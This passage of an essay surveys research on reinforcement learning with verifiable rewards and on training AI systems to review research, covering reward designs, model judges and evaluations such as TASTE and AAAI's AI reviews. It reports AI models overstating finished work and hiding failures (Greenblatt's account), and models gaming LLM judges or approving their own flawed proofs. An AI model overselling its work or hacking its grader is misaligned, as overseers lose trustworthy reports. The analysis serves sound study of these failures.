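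Other researchers have found clear exceptions. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, then solved every puzzle after several stages of RLVR. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a model on mazes shown as images. Before training, the model solved none of the mazes with at least five steps or two turns in up to 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes and some mazes longer than any it had trained on.

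Part of the disagreement may be about how long to train. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that a model first concentrates on solutions it already favours, which can narrow its range, and explores more widely only if training continues. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the narrowing to continued practice on problems the model can already solve. When the researchers trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, it solved more problems in 256 attempts than it had before training. Training on such problems can still work because the model occasionally solves one in a later round, and the update reinforces that success.

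The same researchers also tracked problems that the original model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable during training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original model would have solved some of them in another 256 attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256.

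The choice of tasks probably also matters. The clearest gains are on unusual puzzles and mazes, which the original models could hardly do, while the losses are mostly on standard maths and programming problems. So RLVR can extend a model's abilities, but it doesn't always, and it may narrow the model's range on familiar material.

Even where narrowing is real, its effect on research is uncertain. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, variety helps only if something can pick out the good attempts. Picking out good research ideas takes good judgment, so a model with varied ideas and no reliable reviewer may be less useful than a narrower one that is usually right. Pass@k also counts solved problems rather than different ideas, so a model that solved every problem by the same method could have a perfect score.

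### Overselling on hard-to-check tasks

Commercial models go through many kinds of training, and their behavior on real projects is harder to measure. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described in detail his own experience, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and played down what had gone wrong. They almost never said they were unsure whether their work was any good.

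In several of his examples, the model could judge the work but didn't volunteer its judgment. He had AI systems write questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, and an early version gave away one of the steps in the question itself. The model presented a neat sample without comment when he asked to see some of the data, but identified the problem immediately when he asked whether it noticed any issues. A model that had skipped part of a task would usually admit this if he asked directly. The RLVR model in Damani and colleagues' experiment also retained information about which answers were right that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

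Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but not reliably. Reviewers did reasonably well in straightforward cases. In harder ones, the write-up sometimes convinced them that the first copy had achieved something it hadn't, and they were much more likely to miss cheating unless Greenblatt told them what kind to look for. Good reviews were also a surprisingly poor indicator of real progress, because runs in which the model cheated accomplished less but looked better. This is what Wentworth's account of slop would predict, with an AI judge in place of a human one.

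Greenblatt can't see how the models were trained, but he suspects the cause is reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks, where graders reward work that looks complete. If he is right, unreliable rewards are more to blame than verifiable ones, and adding more tasks with poor graders could make the problem worse. Unwillingness is also hard to separate from inability, since a model may describe a failed project as a success because it can't identify why it failed.

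His observations are one user's experience, and he gives reasons to treat them as untypical. He runs agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this behaviour. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less. He thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and a quick human check doesn't help much. Reviewing research includes many such tasks.

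### Comparing models at different stages of training

A direct test would compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Inspecting Intelligence proposes doing this for philosophy, forecasting and other open-ended work. If RLVR erodes the relevant abilities, an earlier checkpoint might do such work better than the finished model, and AI companies could develop that version separately and give safety researchers access to it. Companies probably save checkpoints already to resume interrupted training runs.

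The essay suggests starting with open models that come in several versions and with forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known. Other questions could contain a trap, such as asking why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent (he didn't) or which error makes the Riemann hypothesis false (nobody knows whether it is). Trained philosophers would grade the reasoning more than the verdict, checking whether the model noticed the trap and weighed the alternatives. They could also grade the best of many attempts to see whether the model could still give a good answer, even if it seldom did.

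The author knew of nobody who had run such a comparison. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran a similar study in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They gave 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open family of models, 15 tasks that included story writing and contested moral and political questions. Each checkpoint wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and the researchers measured how much the responses differed in meaning.

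Most of the variety disappeared before RLVR began. One line of models, built for step-by-step reasoning, lost 62% of it while learning to imitate worked examples and another 4% in training on preferences, then regained 4% during RLVR. A second line, built to answer directly, lost 38%, 23% and 5% at the same stages. Models that went straight from pretraining to RLVR kept 93% of the original variety. Exceptions included grade-school maths problems, where RLVR alone removed 37% of the original variety from the models built to answer directly.

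These figures suggest that RLVR probably didn't cause most of the sameness in current models' writing, though it may have contributed. Some of the worked examples for the reasoning models came from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself gone through RLVR, so RLVR may have affected those models indirectly. A model can also lose variety without its work getting worse. On story writing, an AI judge preferred the less varied models to the original in more than 97% of comparisons. The models that had received only RLVR kept nearly all their variety and won about half the time, so their stories were no better than before.

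Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety and quality of what the models wrote, not how well they judged. Researchers could test judgment by giving the same checkpoints papers with planted errors and unsupported conclusions. They could then compare the pretrained model with the versions that had received only RLVR, since no other training separates them. A pretrained model often ignores instructions, though, and might write a poor review for that reason alone. RLVR may also teach skills that a reviewer needs, such as checking steps and keeping track of a long argument. A model trained with RLVR could therefore write the better review even if the training had made it less willing to express doubt.

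## Whether a cheap training signal for judgment can be built

Chen and colleagues could train a model to judge maths answers because they had an answer key. Nobody has one for research papers, so a developer who wants to train a reviewer in the same way needs another source of reward. She could use human referees' ratings, a judge trained on problems with known answers, experts' grades for proofs, what happened after a paper came out, or errors that she plants herself. Each of these makes only part of reviewing trainable, and a model that trains for long enough against an imperfect judge may learn to fool it.

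### Imitating human referees

Old reviews are the easiest labels to find. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, publishes its referees' reports with their numerical ratings. For *ReviewRL*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) assembled about 17,900 papers with human ratings, most of them from ICLR, to train a 7-billion-parameter reviewer model. For each paper, a helper model writes three questions about its novelty and methods and searches an online archive for related work. The reviewer model reads the paper and the search results, reasons about them, writes a review and gives a rating from 1 to 10.

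The reward is an equally weighted average of two parts. One is mostly a measure of how close the rating comes to the human average:

closeness = exp(−(human average − model's rating)² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets how fast the reward falls as the ratings move apart, and the model also loses reward if it leaves out a required part of the review. For the other part of the reward, a second language model compares the review with a reference review of the same paper. The reward is 1 if the second model prefers the new review and 0 if not. Some of the reference reviews are a model's summary of what the human referees wrote.

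Training improved the model's ranking of papers much more than its ratings. On 472 papers from a later conference, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.335 to 0.634, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The mean squared error fell only from 2.83 to 2.59, so the typical miss went from about 1.7 points to 1.6. Both errors are far below the 12.0 of an untrained model of the same size, but that model is a weak baseline. The test papers' ratings were spread roughly evenly across the scale, so giving every paper 5.5 would have produced an error of about 6.75.

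Most human ratings in Zeng and colleagues' training data lie between 5 and 6, so a model that always answers "about 6" is seldom far wrong. When they started reinforcement learning without first teaching the model to imitate well-reasoned reviews, it gave more or less that answer every time. To avoid this, they had to combine the imitation stage with extra training on papers that people had rated very high or very low.

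Training the model to match the ratings also did little to improve its written reviews. Without the second part of the reward, the reviews were generic, and their scores were no better than before reinforcement learning. With it, the score for analytical depth rose from 3.99 to 4.18 out of 5, and the score for making correct claims rose from 4.18 to 4.52. But a language model gave all these scores, so it is unclear whether an editor would have noticed the difference.

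No part of the reward depends on whether a criticism is true. Suppose the vaccination paper's human referees all overlooked the Saturday opening and gave the paper an average score of 6. With σ set to 1 for illustration, a model that also overlooks it and answers 6 gets the full closeness reward of 1, while a model that spots the problem and answers 3 gets 0.01. The judge might make up for this by preferring the second review, but only if it can recognize that the objection is good. Training a model to imitate referees can bring it up to their level, but after that the training starts to penalize it for noticing problems they missed.

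Two later systems tried to tie reviews more closely to the paper under review. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) has the model read one section at a time and keep a log of claims to check, open questions and notes. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log. With the vaccination paper, the model might first record "reminders raised attendance" as a claim to verify, then downgrade it to "weak" when it reaches the line about Saturdays.

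The reward has four parts. The model loses marks for invalid steps, such as citing an entry that doesn't exist or finishing before it has read every main section. It gains marks for a complete review, for technical depth and grounding in the paper as scored by a judge, and for a rating close to the human average. The rating part is very lenient, because each point of error lowers the score by only a ninth of the maximum. A model that always answered 5 would get at least 0.89 on this part for any paper with a human average between 4 and 6.

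The new way of reading seems to have mattered more than the reward. Fang and colleagues rebuilt ReviewRL with the same underlying model and reward functions as ProReviewer, then tested both systems on 115 papers, each with one planted error. ProReviewer's reviews mentioned 27% of the errors, and the rebuilt ReviewRL's mentioned 17%. People who had reviewed for AI conferences also compared reviews of 50 papers without knowing which system wrote them. They preferred ProReviewer to every other system on technical depth, grounding and usefulness to the authors, though sometimes only narrowly.

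Much of the improvement from reinforcement learning was in basic competence. The share of attempts that produced a valid review rose from 29.2% to 98.7%, while the quality of valid reviews rose by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an audit of 120 points from the reviews, the log supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the cited log entries were faithful to the paper, partly because the model misread complicated tables. The reward can't close this gap, because a program can confirm that a log entry exists much more easily than it can confirm that the entry is true.

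ProReviewer reads only the text of the paper, so it can't inspect figures or assess novelty. Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026), in *REM-CTX*, supply both in writing. One model describes the figures and another summarizes a literature search, and the reviewer earns a reward for agreeing with them:

agreement = sentences that agree with the added material / sentences that discuss it

A review with ten sentences about the figures, eight of which agree with the description, scores 0.8, while a review with only one safe sentence scores 1. If the literature search misses the earlier studies of appointment reminders, the model also gets a higher score for repeating the vaccination paper's claim to be first than for correcting it.

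The rest of the reward comes mainly from nine scores for what the review contains, including criticism, praise and suggestions. During training, the criticism score tended to fall when most of the others rose, including the score for agreement about novelty. Taechoyotin and Acuna suggest grouping the scores in future so that they conflict less. Their system beat six others on the sum of the nine scores, but unlike most of the others, it had been trained on that sum.

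### Learning to judge where the answers are known

A developer could avoid relying on human opinions by training a judge on problems with definite answers, then using it on problems that lack them. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) did this within mathematics in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. To improve a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, they had it write 16 answers to each problem in a large set. A much larger model marked the answers right or wrong. They then trained a third model, with 32 billion parameters, to judge answers using about 19,000 of these examples. It received a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the mark and 0 otherwise.

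Next they trained the small model on 3,000 new problems, using the judge's scores as the reward. The judge wasn't given reference answers. They chose problems whose answers are expressions that a simple rule can't compare reliably. The table shows the small model's average score on five sets of competition problems after different kinds of training.

| Source of the reward | Answer available to it? | Average score |
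|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 35.2% |
| Simple rule | Yes | 35.7% |
| 32-billion model, no training as a judge | No | 41.9% |
| Trained judge | No | 43.4% |
| Trained judge | Yes | 43.2% |

The judge did as well without the answers as with them. The rule looks worse here than it usually would because the researchers picked problems it couldn't handle. On easier problems, the rule raised the score to 39.6%, still below the judge's score without answers.

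*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a similar result. After 100 training updates, a model trained on a judge's scores solved 76.8% of a standard set of 500 maths problems, up from 72.2% before training. A model trained on the answer key solved 76.9%. Random rewards gave only 72.8%, so the improvement came from the information in the judge's scores. On two sets of harder problems, the judge-trained model did better on one and the model trained on the answer key did better on the other.

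For mathematics, a model judge can replace an answer key, at least in short training runs. Two other results from Aggarwal and colleagues make it less likely that such a judge would also work for research. The first concerns the judge's strength. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on scores from a copy of itself that had not been trained to judge, its average rose from 35.2% to 38.8%, so a model can improve somewhat by judging itself. Training that copy as a judge brought no further gain (37.8%), although the same training did help the 32-billion-parameter judge. A company training its best model has no stronger model to use as a judge, so it may get only the smaller improvement.

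The second concerns how far a judge's skill transfers. Some judges learned from answers written by other models, and they got better at marking those answers. But the small model reached 41.1% and 40.4% when trained with these judges, slightly less than with an untrained judge. If judging skill doesn't transfer between answers written by different models to the same kind of maths problem, it is hard to be confident that it will transfer from maths to clinical trials. The researchers also trained models on open-ended requests with no right answer, and those models improved, but the judge was untrained, so they did not test whether practice on maths makes a judge better at such requests.

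### Training a grader alongside a prover

A proof written in ordinary mathematical language resembles a research paper more than a numerical answer does. A reader has to judge whether each step follows, because no program can check such a proof line by line as Lean checks a formal one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader for these proofs and then used it to train a prover.

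Researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. The grader listed the issues in a proof and then scored it, and received a higher reward the closer its score was to the mathematician's.

A grader could still get full marks by correctly giving a bad proof 0 but inventing the reasons, like a referee who rejects the vaccination paper for a misprint that isn't there. So the mathematicians also scored the grader's reports, and a second grader, the *meta-verifier*, learned from those scores to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. The first grader's original reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct score with invented reasons earned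 little or nothing.

After this change, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier itself measured that quality, so some of the rise could come from the grader learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and took the mathematicians longer to find. Because a flaw is easier to confirm than to find, Shao and colleagues had the grader write several independent reports on each new proof. When a report described a problem, the meta-verifier checked it several times and took a majority vote. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no problems in any report, the proof got a score of 1. Unclear cases went to the experts or were thrown away. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure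 replaced the human labels entirely. The researchers say its labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks, but they give no figures.

The prover also had to grade its own work. Its reward was

0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-assigned score) × (quality of its self-criticism)

A prover scores 1 for a sound proof that it correctly describes as sound, 0.24 for a worthless proof that it calls worthless with good reasons, and 0 for a worthless proof that it presents as perfect. Because admitting failure scores higher than bluffing but much lower than succeeding, the best strategy is to find and fix the flaws before submitting the proof.

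The result is the best evidence so far that a trained judge can support real progress. When the system could write, grade and revise many proofs of each problem, it solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human scored 90. Mathematicians graded these final proofs, so the system can't have done well merely by satisfying its own grader. Other work, such as *ProofVerifier* (2026), also addresses checking proofs in ordinary language.

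The system accepted the hardest proofs only after they passed 64 separate reports. If each report has a 5% chance of detecting a certain flaw and the reports are independent, the flaw gets past all 64 only about 4% of the time. But one model wrote all the reports, so a kind of mistake it never detects would pass every time. That risk is limited in competition mathematics, because the methods are well known and experts can settle disputes. The reward also applies to a problem that somebody else has already chosen, so it can't teach a model to judge whether a theorem was worth proving.

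### Labels from what happens later

The closest thing to an answer key for a paper's importance is what happens to it later. A developer could take old papers, show a model only what was known when they appeared, and reward it for predicting what became of them. As discussed earlier, there are too few replications to use for this, and retraction data contain too many mislabelled papers. Citations and experimental results have different problems.

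Nearly every paper has a citation count, so labels are no longer scarce. A developer could pair papers from the same field and month and reward the model for picking the one that later drew more citations. Pairing them this way removes the advantage of being older or in a bigger field. The labels would be noisy. If the more cited paper is the more important one in 65% of pairs, then J, the reward's informativeness, is 0.3, and by the earlier formula it takes about 11 such labels to match one that is always right. There are enough papers to supply the extra labels.

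Bias is a bigger problem than noise here. Papers also gather citations because their authors are famous, their topic is fashionable, or they release a dataset that everybody uses. Hiding the authors' names deals with only the first. If the developer then uses the trained judge to reward an AI author, the author may learn to choose fashionable topics, and the judge will score that as better taste.

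Experimental results are a cleaner label because they don't depend on a referee's opinion. The model reads the plan for an experiment and gives the probability of a specified outcome, and the developer compares the forecast with the result. Suppose the model reads the plan for the 20-clinic trial and gives a 70% chance that reminders raise attendance by at least 5 points. Under the squared penalty that Damani and colleagues used, it loses 0.09 if they do and 0.49 if they don't. The penalty is smallest on average when the model states its true estimate.

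Forecasting results is still a different skill from choosing experiments. An experiment whose outcome everyone can predict is usually a waste of money, so a good forecaster would be most useful for identifying experiments whose results she can't predict. Most of those aren't worth running either, so somebody has to decide which uncertainties matter. For example, the number of patients at Clinic A with a middle name beginning with R is unknown, but it isn't worth paying to find out.

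Forecasts might help with the old problem that rejected proposals never produce results. Where experiments are cheap, a developer could run a random sample of the rejected proposals and use those results as labels too. This might be affordable in machine learning, where Wen and colleagues' agents worked cheaply. A funder choosing between clinical trials couldn't do it, and even in machine learning, the small experiments that give quick labels may be of little use for predicting the results of the large ones that matter most.

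### Planted errors and multiple choice

A developer who plants errors in a paper knows which objections to reward, but if the model flags a real mistake that nobody planted, that counts as a false alarm. Dropping the penalty for false alarms is no better, because a model that earns 1 whenever its review mentions the planted error can earn it every time by objecting to every sentence in the paper.

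One solution is to show the model both versions of the paper in random order and ask which is sounder. Any mistakes in the original paper are in both versions, so they don't affect the comparison. But the model can now compare the two texts and judge only the sentence that differs, which lets it skip the search through the whole paper that makes up most of a referee's work.

Multiple-choice questions have the same weakness. "Which of these could explain the higher attendance at Clinic A?" is easy to mark, but if Saturday opening is on the list, the model no longer has to think of it. Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much such lists help on maths and engineering problems. Without the options, OpenAI's o3 scored 62.9% instead of 69.1%, and the open model Qwen3-235B scored 55.6% instead of 69.3%. In one case they examined closely, the model worked backward from the options when it had them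 and made false assumptions when it didn't.

Multiple-choice problems were also worse for training. The researchers wrote problems on the same subjects in different formats and trained a separate copy of one small model on each format. The copy trained to write out full mathematical expressions averaged 31.8% across all the tests, while the copy trained on multiple choice averaged 25.2%. On one difficult set of multiple-choice science questions, the first copy scored 43.6% and the second 29.3%, even though the second had practised the format. The models were solving problems rather than judging papers, but the result suggests that turning reviewing into a multiple-choice quiz would lose much of its training value.

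Rewarding a model for finding planted errors without a list of options still makes it search the paper, and this is probably the most practical reward for error-finding outside mathematics. ProReviewer found 27% of planted errors without any reward aimed at finding them, so direct training could improve on that considerably. It would mostly teach a model to notice contradictions, though, because changing one number or conclusion usually makes it conflict with the rest of the paper. A study built entirely on a bad assumption may contain no such contradiction.

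### When the author learns to fool the judge

Most of these rewards rely at some point on a language model as a judge, and the main objection to them is that models under training exploit such judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested when this happens. They treated one large model as the standard of quality and had it score answers to everyday requests from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller models to reproduce those scores and used them as judges to train other models. The large model's scores served as a check on whether rising scores from the judges meant better answers.

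Every model trained against a judge that gave its score straight away ended up hacking the reward. The judge's score climbed close to 9 while the standard's score fell. A larger judge only delayed this. Giving a judge a rubric, a list of criteria that the standard wrote for each request, raised its agreement with the standard from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the hacking continued.

When models were trained with judges that reasoned before giving a score, the standard's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then steeply. But when the researchers read one model's outputs, they found it was no longer doing what users asked. In all of the more than 100 examples they inspected, it had instead produced text designed to get high marks from evaluators. The standard still gave this text high marks after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn about the pattern.

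The trick also worked on an evaluator that wasn't used in training. GPT-4.1 judges the creative-writing section of a well-known benchmark, and the model won about 90% of its comparisons there. That put a small model from 2024 just behind o3 and ahead of several much larger systems, so the training would have looked like a great success from the scores alone.

This evidence is limited. Only one of the three models that Liu and colleagues started from did so well on the outside benchmark. The requests were ordinary ones rather than research papers, and the standard of quality was itself a language model with weaknesses that could be exploited. Even so, the experiment is a worrying precedent for AI reviewers. One language model helped to reward ReviewRL and another scored the results. Training lasted only 15 updates, which may have been too few for any such trick to develop, and the scores might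 not have revealed it.

Testing a judge before training with it doesn't give much protection. After training, Liu and colleagues' two kinds of judge agreed with the standard almost equally often, yet they led to very different results. Aggarwal and colleagues compared ways of checking answers on 168 difficult examples, chosen because a simple rule and o3 had disagreed about them. A small model built for checking answers agreed with people on 83% of the examples, and the rule on only 6%. But when they used each as the reward on problems with complicated answers, the trained model's average score fell from 13.3% to 9.5% with the small checker and rose to 16.3% with the rule. A large general-purpose model, which had agreed with people 95% of the time, raised it to 31.8%. The choice of examples put the rule at a disadvantage, but the comparison was still misleading about whether the rule or the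 small checker was safer to train on. As in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a check's average accuracy was a poor guide to how well it would work in training.

The danger is greatest when a model learns from its own grades. Shao and colleagues found that a prover asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when a separate grader easily found flaws. If those assessments were the reward, the quickest way for the model to earn more would be to approve everything. Every attempt would soon get the same mark, and the model would stop learning despite its perfect scores. DeepSeekMath-V2 addresses this by rewarding the prover for agreeing with the separate grader, so approving a bad proof lowers its reward.

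That system also shows that hacking isn't inevitable, since its final proofs satisfied human mathematicians. Two features probably helped. The grader kept training on the prover's latest work, while Liu and colleagues' judges stayed fixed as the models learned to exploit them. The grader also had to identify a specific flaw that another check could confirm, which is harder to fake than an overall impression. Both features depend on steps being objectively valid or invalid. A developer could also keep retraining a judge of importance, but each round would need new labels from people, who might be fooled in the same ways.

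### Which of the four jobs has a usable reward

| Reviewer's job | Best reward available | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Expert-trained proof graders; planted errors | Mistakes that run consistently through a whole paper |
| Testing whether the evidence supports the claims | Planted false conclusions; forecasts of replications | Explanations that neither the developer nor the judge has thought of |
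| Judging novelty and importance | Agreement with a literature search; citations | Work that the search misses; the difference between importance and popularity |
| Choosing between proposals | Forecasts of results; experts' preferences | The value of knowing the result; most of what the rejected projects would have found |

Error-finding is the only part of judging research with a reward that developers could use with much confidence today, and the evidence is strong only for mathematical proofs. Outside mathematics, planted errors also provide definite answers, but nobody in the work above has trained a model on them at scale. Having a usable reward for error-finding somewhat weakens the production-first argument, since verifier's law suggests that this skill could improve quickly.

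A model can practise testing claims against evidence by looking for false conclusions that a developer has planted, and replications provide a small number of real cases. The hard part is thinking of an alternative explanation that nobody has listed, and a good one can be rewarded only if the judge recognizes it. Shao and colleagues' approach might carry over, since a specific objection, such as the Saturday opening, is easier to confirm than to come up with. Experts in each field would first have to score enough objections to train the initial judge.

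Every available reward for judging importance or choosing between proposals relies on a proxy, such as referees' votes, citations, or whether a forecast came true. A little training on these proxies may well improve a model's judgment, just as a student learns from seeing which papers her field admires. Training hard on them is riskier, because the model may get better at predicting which work is admired without getting better at recognizing which work deserves it. Detecting this problem would require people who can judge the work to read it themselves.

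## How well current systems produce and review research

Current systems do best at the parts of research with the best training signals. They can find real errors in published papers, and they can improve a benchmark score faster than experienced researchers expect to do it themselves. They are much worse at deciding which project is worth pursuing. The studies behind these findings used different models, subjects and measures, so they support rough comparisons at most.

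### Choosing between research proposals

The most direct test of research judgment is TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), in which a model is given two proposals for AI safety experiments and must pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. The 53% and 77% agreement rates used earlier to estimate the harm from noisy labels come from TASTE.

Baig and colleagues collected 93 real proposals from an Anthropic research fellowship and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have prompted them. They added some questions of their own, discarded weak ones, and had the model write 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four researchers scored each set of three, first alone and then again after discussing them in pairs.

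Most of these judgments were left out of the test. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if the same researcher had scored both with strong confidence after the discussion, at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. That left 92 pairs. Removing close calls makes the answer key more reliable, but it also makes TASTE easier than a funder's choice among several proposals that all look reasonable.

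To estimate how well a person would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from the two other researchers who had scored the same proposals but hadn't discussed them with the first researcher. For each proposal, they picked one of these two researchers' scores at random, then checked whether the higher score went to the proposal that the first researcher had scored higher. Excluding ties, it did 77% of the time. The figure was 83% for pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs qualify.

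The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing could explain the scores of all the other models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest at general computer work.

With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The real margins are probably wider, because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the chance of at least one scoring as well as it did would have been more than one in three.

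Fable 5's score rose with more thinking, which suggests that it isn't just luck. It scored 48% when set to think briefly and 60% when set to think as long as it could. When it had to score each proposal without seeing the other, it went from 46% to 58%. Of the five models Baig and colleagues tested this way, only Fable 5 improved in both formats. However, a 12-point gain is only about 11 pairs.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, compared with 60% overall. If both figures come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, while random guessing would get about 9. A score that far below chance suggests that it consistently favored something the researchers didn't value.

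In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and Baig and colleagues think the models erred by favouring whichever answered it more closely. The instructions had told both the models and the researchers not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points, or about three pairs. So part of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers may come from following the prompt too closely, which should be easier to fix than poor judgment. But the 69% score covers only a subset of 74 pairs and has a margin of error of about 10 points.

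Other weaknesses look harder to fix. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave its choice by as much as 25 points. Examples of the researchers' past choices helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a researcher liked, which lets a model predict that researcher's choices without judging the research.

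The answer key also contains a lot of opinion. Baig and colleagues analysed why researchers disagreed before the filtering. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so a model that disagrees with the key could sometimes be right.

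### Counterexamples to published theorems

A false theorem is a much better target for a machine reviewer, because a single counterexample proves it false. In October 2026, MathArena, a project that tests language models on mathematics, published a search for such counterexamples. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, summarizes it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from preprints and look for explicit cases where they fail.

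| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| The wording is wrong but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The percentages in the bottom row correspond to 39 and 2 papers. If the rate of major errors had stayed the same, about 8 of the 137 later papers should have had one, and the chance of finding 2 or fewer would be only about 1%. The drop is therefore probably real, but 2 papers are too few to say how large it is.

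According to Gehrunger, the researchers had each counterexample verified and then classified by severity, but his summary doesn't say whether people or programs verified them. Either can confirm a counterexample fairly easily, as with the formula n² + n + 41. Severity is more a matter of opinion, since mathematicians may disagree about whether a repair is simple.

The search doesn't measure how many errors the model missed, because nobody knows how many there were. About 10% of the earlier papers contain a major error if GPT-6.1 Sol finds 60% of such errors, and about 30% do if it finds only 20%. The search also looked only for false theorems, so it would miss a fatal gap in the proof of a true theorem, which has no counterexample to find.

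Gehrunger offers two possible explanations for the drop. He thinks it likely that some authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds. Those authors would remove the errors that models can detect and leave the rest, so a later search with a similar model would find few errors even if many remained. He also suggests that models may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that AI helped to write. Over a quarter of the preprints from August and September acknowledged using AI.

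In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker based on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers. False alarms are a bigger problem outside mathematics, because an alleged mistake in an experiment is harder to confirm than a counterexample.

### AI reviews at a large conference

In late 2025 the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave an AI review to all 22,977 papers that entered full review in its main track. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

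The system reviewed each paper in five stages, covering its framing of the problem, its clarity, the sufficiency of its tests, its correctness and its significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The reviews were clearly labeled and contained no scores or recommendations. They supplemented at least two human reviews of each paper and didn't replace any.

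Authors, referees and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, about 2,000 on AI reviews and the rest on human ones. They rated statements about each review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest differences in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points nobody had considered (0.61). They did worse on the other three, which were overemphasizing minor issues (0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

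Responding was voluntary, and the responses about AI reviews cover at most 9% of the papers. Authors liked the AI reviews more than referees and committee members did. Authors may have been more forgiving of a review that couldn't recommend rejecting their paper.

The referees and committee members thought AI and human reviewers noticed different things. About 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Of the four jobs of reviewing, the system was useful for finding errors and weak at judging importance.

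Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted errors. They used a language model to insert flaws into papers accepted at the previous year's conference, and another model to check whether each review pointed out the flaw. The table compares the full system with the same kind of model given a single instruction to write a review.

| What the flaw affected | Number of flaws | Single instruction | Full system |
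|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of the problem | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Sufficiency of the tests | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| **All** | **783** | **43%** | **64%** |

The full system did better than the single instruction in every row without further training the model, so part of the weakness of AI reviewers comes from how people use them. Both versions did best on correctness and worst on significance. The checkability view predicts this order, though the planted flaws in some rows may have been easier to spot.

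The significance stage alone caught 53% of the flaws in that row, compared with 45% in the final review. The system found some flaws and then left them out, so it did not identify which of its criticisms mattered. A human referee makes the same kind of mistake if she finds the Saturday opening in the vaccination paper but spends her report on typographical errors.

This test measures missed errors, which MathArena's search does not, because the researchers know which errors they planted. But it doesn't count false alarms. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites false-positive rates of up to 35% for tools that look for errors in papers.

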